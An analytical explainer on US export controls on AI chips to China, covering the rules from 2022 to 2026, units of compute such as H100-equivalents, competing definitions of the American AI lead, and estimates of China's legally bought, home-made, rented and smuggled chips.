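# How many months of AI lead chip export controls buy, and who bears the burden

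## The chip controls, China's sources of compute, and the units of count

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has revised the restrictions several times, mostly to tighten them and once, in January 2026, to loosen them. Its reasons are partly military. The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The controls are also meant to keep the United States ahead. Shortly before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher quote him in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to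 the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Analysts often express the AI lead gained from chip export controls in months, but their figures differ. Much of the difference comes from what they count as Chinese compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, and from the unit they use to measure it. The controls also affect companies unevenly. Some Chinese firms cannot get the chips they need, while others wait longer or pay more, and chipmakers and data-centre owners outside China lose customers.

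### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of these calculations at once. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, released the H100 in 2022, and analysts still use it as their reference chip.

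An AI chip's processor sits idle when it has to wait for data, so manufacturers package it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of memory. CSIS puts the speed of modern HBM at 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes a second for ordinary memory. Only three companies made HBM in quantity in 2023 (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States), and Chinese manufacturers struggle to match them.

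No single chip can train a leading model in a useful time. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, a round figure for a very large model, and each H100 sustains 40 per cent of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second. One chip would need about 8,000 years, 2,000 chips would need four years, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. These figures assume the chips share the work without loss. In practice each chip does part of the work and must exchange results with the others after every step, so a slow connection leaves all of them idle. Developers therefore put training chips in one cluster, a group joined by a fast network, and a thousand chips spread across fifty places are a poor substitute for a thousand in one cluster.

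ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from a policy newsletter that welcomed the latest controls, sets the threshold for frontier training at clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which is generous by the arithmetic above.

Training also competes for chips with experiments and serving. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea before a laboratory uses it in a full training run. Serving, which means running a finished model to answer its users, needs chips all day, and more of them as the number of users grows. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and a popular product has fewer left for its next model.

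The three jobs don't need the same hardware, though. A final training run calls for one large cluster of the best chips, whereas serving can be spread across many sites and can use weaker ones. Chinese firms had already begun to divide the work this way. According to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, some ran their models on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, while developers largely preferred Nvidia's for training. Serving still takes a great deal of compute. According to ChinaTalk, a laboratory that copies or steals a stronger model needs chips to offer it to the public at scale.

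### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Most of the rules depend on a measure that BIS calls total processing performance (TPP). It is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second at its peak, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's published specifications for the H100 imply about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit values the chip does half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. BIS has at various times paired TPP with limits on interconnect speed (how fast a chip trades data with its neighbours), performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) and memory bandwidth.

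In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second, or any computer containing such chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with interconnects slowed to stay under the second limit.

A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the definition's interconnect test with one based on performance density, which put the A800 and H800 under control. The general TPP threshold stayed at 4,800, and a lower threshold of 1,600 applied only to chips with high performance density, so CSIS oversimplifies when it describes the change as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might pass on to China, according to the lawyers' summary in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And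 An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

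BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, loosened the controls. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. It now judges applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200, if sales of each product to China are no more than half the quantity shipped to American users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed both limits. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

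The latest rule, which covers rented chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre abroad that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

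### Chips and the machines that make them

In addition to the rules on finished chips, a second set covers the equipment, software and components a country needs to make its own. BIS published the two sets as separate documents in October 2023, with the rules on machinery in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Reports on the controls often treat the two sets as one, but anyone estimating months of lead has to keep them apart because they work at different speeds.

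Blocking a shipment of chips leaves a Chinese data centre short within months, but blocking chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, because a new factory takes years to build, equip and tune until enough of its chips work, and China's existing factories keep producing in the meantime. In September 2023, for example, eleven months after the first controls, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. A smaller figure in nanometres means a more advanced process, and the American threshold was 14 to 16. According to CSIS, SMIC lacked the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it used an older type and built up each fine pattern over several exposures. The Netherlands, home of the main supplier of such machines, agreed that year to restrict some of the older type as well, and in 2024 BIS extended its controls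 to equipment that foreign factories make with American technology.

In 2024 BIS also banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of the HBM2E generation and newer. HBM is a component rather than a machine, so a lack of it limits Chinese chip output as soon as stockpiles run down. It may already be the tightest limit on that output. The research firm SemiAnalysis assumed that HBM would hold back Huawei's production in 2026, and *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) uses that estimate as one half of its own. The paper was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that argues for strong chip controls.

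An estimate of the lead for 2026 or 2027 therefore depends mostly on the chip rules, while one for the early 2030s depends much more on the machinery rules. The two sets of rules also interact. Losing access to Nvidia's chips pushes Chinese buyers towards Huawei, which helps the domestic industry, and the controls on equipment and memory determine how much of that demand Huawei can meet.

### Where China gets its compute

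Chinese developers get their compute by buying chips legally, using chips made in China, smuggling in foreign ones, or renting time on chips in other countries.

China's legally purchased chips include those its firms bought before October 2022, models such as the A800 and H800 that Nvidia could sell until the rules covered them, and weaker models that never crossed a control threshold. Since January 2026 they could also include H200s, but a licence to sell does not guarantee delivery. CNAS cites reports from that month that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the H200 could not enter the country.

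Home production mostly means Huawei's Ascend line. Some of these chips are hard to classify because Chinese companies also have foreign factories make chips they design. According to CNAS, Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. Since these chips were designed in China but made in Taiwan and bought in evasion of the controls, an analyst could reasonably count them as home production or as smuggling, but has to choose one to avoid counting them twice.

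Smuggling is the hardest source to observe. CSIS notes that investigative reporters have found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for entire servers. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled chips, including some with Blackwell chips, though industry insiders call these far from enough for its training needs.

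Remote access means using chips that stay in another company's data centre. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to other countries where the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether that covered a Chinese firm renting time on them. Data centres in Southeast Asia grew because of this ambiguity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Older BIS guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), had treated providing computing capacity as a service outside the export rules. BIS now maintains that a licence was already required where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call BIS's claims about past deals contestable.

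Counting only the chips inside China, or only those that Chinese firms own, leaves out rented chips. Their number understates their importance because they tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do, so ChinaTalk's model gives them a bigger share of the compute fit for frontier training than of total compute.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, examined leading Chinese models and concluded that six of them, from four laboratories, showed signs of Blackwell use. No rule allowed the sale of those chips to China, so ChinaTalk infers that the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them. The models alone don't show which.

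### H100-equivalents and B300-equivalents

Adding up H100s, H200s and Ascends requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed divided by the H100's. Analysts commonly measure speed by total processing performance (TPP).

BIS set the November 2026 threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100e. ChinaTalk gives the same figure. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that puts it at about 750 "H100 or H200 chips", the same number rounded more coarsely. That wording also shows that an H200 counts as exactly one H100e.

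Some conversion rates can be inferred from published totals. CNAS averaged two forecasts of China's 2026 output, one of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips and the other of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D, and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. It assumed that a 910D roughly matches an H100. The total therefore implies that each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H200, or 0.76 H100e.

Some analysts now count in B300-equivalents instead. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, and the method is the same except for a larger divisor, so the same stock of chips gives a smaller number. The size of that divisor is uncertain. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put the November threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's "more advanced chips" without naming the model. Dividing 760 H100e by 330 chips gives 2.3 H100e per chip, which fits the Blackwell generation in 8-bit arithmetic.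 But the B300 gained most of its extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic, where the same calculation gives a ratio well above three. A million H100e is about 430,000 B300-equivalents at the lower rate and fewer than 300,000 at a rate of 3.5, so totals in the two units can't be compared reliably without knowing which rate was used.

Both units measure only peak arithmetic. The H200 counts the same as the H100, but Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. That makes it noticeably better at serving models, where chips often wait on memory. The units also don't reflect how well chips work together or how good their software is. A thousand H100e of Huawei chips counts the same as a thousand H100e of Nvidia chips, although Chinese laboratories mostly trained on Nvidia's as long as they could choose.

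## Choosing what "lead" means and what to compare it with

Totals in H100e measure how much computing power each country has. Public claims about America's AI lead often concern something else, such as how new its chip designs are, how well its models score on tests, or how widely people use those models. These leads differ in size, and a rule that widens one may hardly change another.

### Four kinds of lead

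The officials behind the controls at first spoke about generations of chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described an older policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" and replaced it with a call for as large a lead as possible. CSIS presents this larger lead as a goal for AI, but Sullivan's own example was "advanced logic and memory chips". CSIS also writes that the 2024 memory controls still aimed to keep China at least two generations behind.

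A lead in chip design can be much longer than a lead in models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Bloomberg that people had thought Chinese models were years behind and now realised they were "only months behind". He put Chinese chip designs at most two years behind American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the same week that his company was "a generation ahead" of Huawei. Both chip comparisons are about the quality of the best chips, so they are little help in estimating how many China can make.

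Comparing installed compute takes quantity into account. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put total American capacity at 77 per cent and Chinese capacity at 12 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at about nine to one and calls it a "multiyear lead", compared with a lead of a few months in research and development. These ratios must be converted into months to measure the lead in time.

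People who say China is some number of months behind usually mean model capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways to state such a gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is today. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace.

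Deployment is how much AI a country runs and how widely its people and firms use it. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run nine times as much AI. If China then put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Spare chips don't guarantee use, though. According to an article from the Harvard Kennedy School, AI also spreads through manufacturers willing to install robots and a domestic market large enough to pay for them, and better language models don't automatically create either.

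Some official claims fit none of these categories. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is "trailing substantially". The claim has no unit or measure, so nobody can test it.

### The whole lead and the lead bought

American companies would probably have some lead even without export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so they might buy fewer chips even in a free market. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the chip bans were. One company's experience doesn't show what the whole industry could afford, so anyone estimating the effect of the controls has to assume how many chips Chinese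 companies would buy without them.

To separate the lead that a rule adds from the total lead, an analyst compares the actual world with a baseline, a world without that rule. The choice of baseline can change the answer more than any detail of how the lead is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have 100 units of compute and Chinese developers have 15 under the current rules.

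| Baseline | China's compute in the baseline | China's compute now | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls ever | 50 | 15 | The effect of all the controls together |
| Last year's rule | 20 | 15 | The effect of this year's change |
| Perfect enforcement | 5 | 15 | The compute gained through evasion and exemptions |

On these numbers, the controls as a whole removed 35 units, while the latest change removed 5. A supporter could correctly quote the larger figure and a critic the smaller one. With perfect enforcement the controls could have removed 45 units, so their effective reach, the share of the targeted compute that they stop, is 35 out of 45, or 78 per cent.

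Whether a rule lengthens or shortens the American lead can depend on the baseline. The January 2026 rule shortens the lead relative to the earlier presumption of refusal if Chinese firms receive any H200s. But the loosened rules still give the United States a longer lead than no controls would, because they keep Blackwell chips out of China.

A no-controls baseline requires an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, gives one for Chinese chipmaking in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the most advanced kind, in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more and probably become the largest producer of advanced AI chips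 after TSMC. Western manufacturers would have expected lower profits and invested less, so the baseline changes Western chipmaking as well as Chinese. An analyst who removes only the rules issued since October 2022 leaves the EUV block in place and therefore attributes a much smaller effect to the controls.

Miller judges the controls by their effect on China's chipmaking, its models and its share of AI infrastructure in other countries. He concludes that they badly slowed chipmaking and left Huawei with a negligible share of data centres abroad, but did not seriously slow Chinese models. His evidence on models is weaker than his evidence on chipmaking, because he compares Chinese test scores with American ones and not with the scores Chinese laboratories would have reached with all the chips they wanted. A small gap could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they kept China from catching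 up. Writing in July 2025, Miller allowed that larger American clusters might widen the gap over the next year or two.

Enforcement may matter as much as the rules themselves. In October 2026 Sullivan said that China produces about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, and that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). If those figures are right, perfect enforcement would leave China with about a tenth of the new compute it now gets. The 40 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with Parrack's ratio of nine to one, even though Sullivan compared China with one company's output and Parrack compared two countries. It is also weak evidence, because it comes from a reporter's paraphrase of a spoken remark.

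### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

In May 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic described a possible lead in model capability that readers could easily mistake for the lead that export controls buy. *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To do so, they would have to cut off the smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers use and stop distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the paper's alternative scenario for 2028, governments leave these routes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

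The 12 to 24 months is a forecast of the whole lead. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Subtracting the lead of a few months in the alternative scenario gives the months that new policy would add, but Anthropic doesn't divide them between chip rules and action against distillation. It also gives no calculation for the range. The company has a stake in the answer, since it competes with Chinese developers and says they have harvested its models' outputs.

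ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a rough calculation based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP found that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the leading Chinese ones, including chips the Chinese rent abroad. It converted that ratio into an expected lead of about 13 months and estimated that distillation removes about half of that lead. If IFP is right, ending distillation would bring the lead to the bottom of Anthropic's range without any new chip rule.

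IFP had little direct evidence about distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leaders helps Chinese laboratories even more than IFP estimates, since they can also copy proven techniques and buy training data months later at a much lower price. Anthropic points out that distillation itself takes a minimum amount of compute. Chip rules might therefore weaken distillation too, so their effect cannot simply be added to the effect of action against distillation.

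### When a rule's effect appears

A developer typically needs six to twelve months to buy and install chips, and another six to eighteen to develop and train a model on them. A rule that stops the purchase therefore affects Chinese models roughly one to two years later. Stockpiling lengthens the delay, and CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China around the time of the 2022 controls. A chip shortage can affect a company's ability to serve users sooner, because a finished model can run as soon as the chips are installed. After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek restricted access to it, and Miller presumes that the company lacked the chips to meet demand.

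Rented chips can shorten the delay, because a company that loses its rental contract loses working chips at once. But a rule that only stops new shipments to the data centre lets existing contracts continue.

These delays help us judge early claims about a rule. On 27 November 2026, eight days after the rule on rented chips took effect, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months. No laboratory could have developed a new model under the rule by then, so the figure must be a forecast. Ahmed attributed the pressure partly to a crackdown on distillation, so the nine months don't isolate the effect of the chip rules.

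For the same reason, the capability gap in late 2026 mostly reflects the chip rules of 2024 and 2025. Any models trained on H200s sold under the January 2026 rule would start to appear in 2027. Controls on chipmaking machinery take longer to work. The Netherlands blocked SMIC's first EUV machine in 2019, and machinery controls were still holding back Chinese output in 2025, when the US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips.

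The lead that export controls add also changes from year to year. It starts near zero, grows as American developers install chips that Chinese firms can't buy, and may shrink if Chinese factories catch up. A claim about how many months controls add therefore needs to specify the year.

### How large a lead is enough

Sullivan's aim of as large a lead as possible has no stopping point. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues in ChinaTalk that people base the target more on fear of China than on test scores. Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, yet people keep finding other reasons to think China is catching up, such as its engineers or its electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States,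 but without enough advanced chips it can't turn the extra power into useful compute. If people judge the lead by anxieties like these, it will never seem large enough, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating AI.

That describes the political debate well, but for some purposes, such as defence against hacking, we can estimate how long a lead needs to be. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities, helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. For this purpose, a lead is long enough if defenders can repair the most important systems before a rival has a similar model. Those repairs might take months.

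Another purpose is to let American laboratories slow down for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a passage Qian quotes that the lead over China limits how far they can slow. A seven-month lead would then allow a slowdown of at most seven months. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that the important question is how the gap would change if the Americans slowed, because some Chinese capability comes from American models and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding new models back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil in that time, so the balance might hardly change.

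Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival could do research about 1.9 times as fast. He thinks the United States could therefore slow down somewhat and still keep pace. This makes installed compute, the lead that chip controls affect most directly, a better guide than the capability gap to how much the Americans could slow down.

Sceptics doubt that a short lead is worth much. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) accepts that giving up safety oversight for a year's lead might be rational if that year brought decisive strategic benefits, but argues that racing without safeguards undermines national security. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares AI with the atomic bomb, on which the United States lost its monopoly. Unless the first country to build a far more powerful AI system gains a decisive advantage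 at once, a close follower will soon build one too.

Anthropic's case for a long lead depends on the lead growing by itself. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and stronger models then help build their successors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* supports this only in part, because it explains why a gap persists but not why it would grow. Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day of release would need another training run of perhaps three months to reproduce it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile.

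### Questions to ask of any published figure

- Does it describe chip designs, installed compute, model capability or deployment?
- Is it the whole lead, or only the part that the controls bought?
- What is the baseline, when does it begin, and how much evasion does it assume?
- Does the author change anything besides the chip rules, such as access to American models for distillation?
- Which year does it cover, and have the affected chips had time to produce a model?
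- Is it a measurement of a past gap or a forecast?
- What does the author want the lead for, and does the author gain from the policy?

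## Counting the chips China owns, buys, rents and smuggles

No public record lists all the AI chips that Chinese companies can use. Sellers disclose some sales, but smugglers keep theirs secret and data-centre owners rarely name their tenants. Analysts therefore estimate the total from company accounts, court papers and news reports, with a good deal of guesswork.

### Adding up the supply

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026), Aqib Zakaria estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. He estimated each source of chips separately, converted every chip to H100e by its peak 8-bit speed and added the results.

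Legal purchases from abroad are the best-documented part of China's supply, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and made special models for China. Epoch AI's sales data, which Zakaria used, show about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year, and nearly 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits, and it has only about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. In all, China bought nearly two million chips legally, but most were weak, so they amount to only 460,000 H100e.

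Chinese-made chips add about 904,000 H100e. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms supply the rest. Shipment figures for three of the smaller makers stop around June 2025, so the total is slightly out of date. Buyers can't be sure that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

Zakaria had too few records of smuggled and rented chips to add up, so he ran Monte Carlo simulations. He gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, and a computer picked a value for each at random and calculated the total, 200,000 times. He used the median results as his estimates, about 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips and 1,026,000 of rented ones. The simulations only show what his assumptions imply, and a single news story can change those assumptions. His median for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 until American prosecutors accused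 employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He then raised the minimum in his model, and the median rose to 312,000.

The overall range is probably too wide. The four low ends add up to about 1.75 million and the four high ends to about 4.8 million, so ChinaTalk seems to have calculated the overall range by adding the ranges of the parts. That gives a 90 per cent range only if all four estimates err in the same direction together, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, combining them by the usual sum of squares gives roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Even this narrower range depends on the range for each part being right.

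### A check from the demand side

The next day Nick Corvino published the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated in four steps how much computing China's AI services and laboratories need, without relying on chip sales.

1. Serving. Corvino added up chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses. Together they keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
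2. Idle time in serving. Traffic drops at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods, so he assumed that 55 per cent of serving chips work at any moment. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000.
3. Training. He estimated that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 per cent, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 chips.
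4. Chips that do nothing yet. The serving and training chips come to about 558,000. Many others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve, and Corvino assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole fleet is in use. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The inputs to the early steps are uncertain. Business customers are the largest serving category, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino derived that estimate from figures OpenAI published about its own customers and a guess that Chinese firms use 40 per cent as much as American ones. For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised the number by half because he suspects Chinese laboratories understate their use. He is least confident in the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

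The last step matters far more, because dividing by 20 per cent multiplies the earlier result by five. Corvino took the 20 per cent from conversations and from the range other people commonly propose. At 30 per cent the total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10 per cent it rises to 5.6 million.

Corvino may also have allowed for idle chips twice. He defines the 20 per cent as the share of all chips running at a given moment, and he lists training hardware idle between runs among the reasons it is so low. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, from steps two and three. Taken literally, his definition implies dividing only the running chips by 20 per cent. These are 237,000 in serving plus an average of about 34,000 in training, which is 298 million hours spread over a year. The result is 1.4 million, half the published figure. If the 20 per cent is instead the share of chips that companies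 have put into service, the published total stands, but four out of five chips that China has acquired would be unused, which is hard to believe in a country short of chips.

Zakaria and Corvino say they compared numbers only after both had finished, so neither adjusted his answer to fit the other's. Their agreement still proves little, because Corvino's estimate would have fallen well inside Zakaria's range even if he had assumed 15 per cent (giving 3.7 million) or 25 per cent (giving 2.2 million) instead of 20. The demand method is better at setting a minimum, because Chinese companies could hardly run their present services and training on far fewer than half a million H100e.

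China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. Chinese totals of this kind usually refer to 16-bit operations, of which an H100 does about 990 trillion a second, so the figure equals about 1.9 million H100e. That is close to Zakaria's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which excludes rented ones. The close match may be partly coincidence, since the ministry may include old, weak chips that Zakaria ignored and may miss smuggled ones.

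### Why the Institute for Progress counts more

In October 2026 IFP estimated a much larger total of 4.6 million H100e, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site that cites the South China Morning Post. The estimate covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That growth would account for more than two-fifths of the total increase, but IFP made the forecast before the November rule on rented chips.

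Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that nearly a quarter of China's supply is rented and a further fifth is smuggled. The rented part is about 1 million H100e in both counts. A fifth of IFP's 4.6 million total is about 0.9 million smuggled, twice Zakaria's figure. The remaining 2.7 million must be legal imports and Chinese-made chips, for which Zakaria has less than 1.4 million. Most of the gap is therefore in these two categories, which people regard as the easiest to count.

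The counts differ partly because Zakaria's sales and smuggling data mostly end in 2025, while IFP's count includes 2026. CNAS's average forecast for Huawei's output in 2026 was 390,000 H100e. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards this year to run AI. These cards fall just under the export limits. Since the general limit is a TPP of 4,800 and an H100 has about 15,800, each card counts for at most 0.3 H100e, and a million of them for at most 300,000. If IFP included the cards, they and Huawei's output explain about 0.7 million of the 1.3 million H100e difference. The rest could come from higher conversion rates for Chinese chips or larger estimates of how many were made, but the press accounts don't give the cause.

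The research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops of computing power in China for 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At the same 16-bit conversion, this is about 2.6 million H100e, compared with 3.6 million in IFP's count.

ChinaTalk has since raised its estimate. Its November 2026 model puts rented chips at about a fifth of Chinese compute, including 1.2 million H100e in large clusters. That implies a total of around 6 million H100e, twice the April figure. Seven months of new chips can't easily account for the doubling, so much of it probably comes from the change of model. A citation of ChinaTalk's estimate is ambiguous unless it gives the date.

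### Smuggled chips

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS working paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later estimates of smuggling build on this paper. Part of their evidence came from 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for individual cards. Multiplied out, these figures imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the paper calls the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

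Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 by counting smuggled chips twice, once as they left legitimate sellers and once as they were sold to buyers in China. The two totals should be similar because every smuggled chip goes through both steps.

To estimate departures, Epoch AI listed the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported. The allegations cover about 282,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of which come from two cases, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch AI lowered the figures because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It also raised them because it assumes investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling.

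Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did. In a simple hand calculation, taking three-quarters of Supermicro's and half of Megaspeed's as midpoints reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. Multiplying by about 80 per cent, Epoch AI's general allowance for inaccurate reports, gives 153,000. Dividing that by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's full simulation. The result depends mostly on the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text allows anything from 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote gives 60 as the upper end. At 10 per cent the estimate would be 1.5 million, and at 80 per cent it would be 190,000.

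To estimate sales inside China, Epoch AI followed CNAS and multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. Newspaper reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150. It assumed that each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling during the months of 2025 when the H20 was banned and demand for smuggled chips rose. It also assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and that end users arrange the rest themselves. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

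Epoch AI then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on departures, and got its headline estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than that of either simulation. Averaging narrows a range when the errors are independent, but these are only partly independent, because several cases appear in both lists and both estimates depend on what reporters happened to uncover. The true uncertainty is probably closer to that of the separate estimates.

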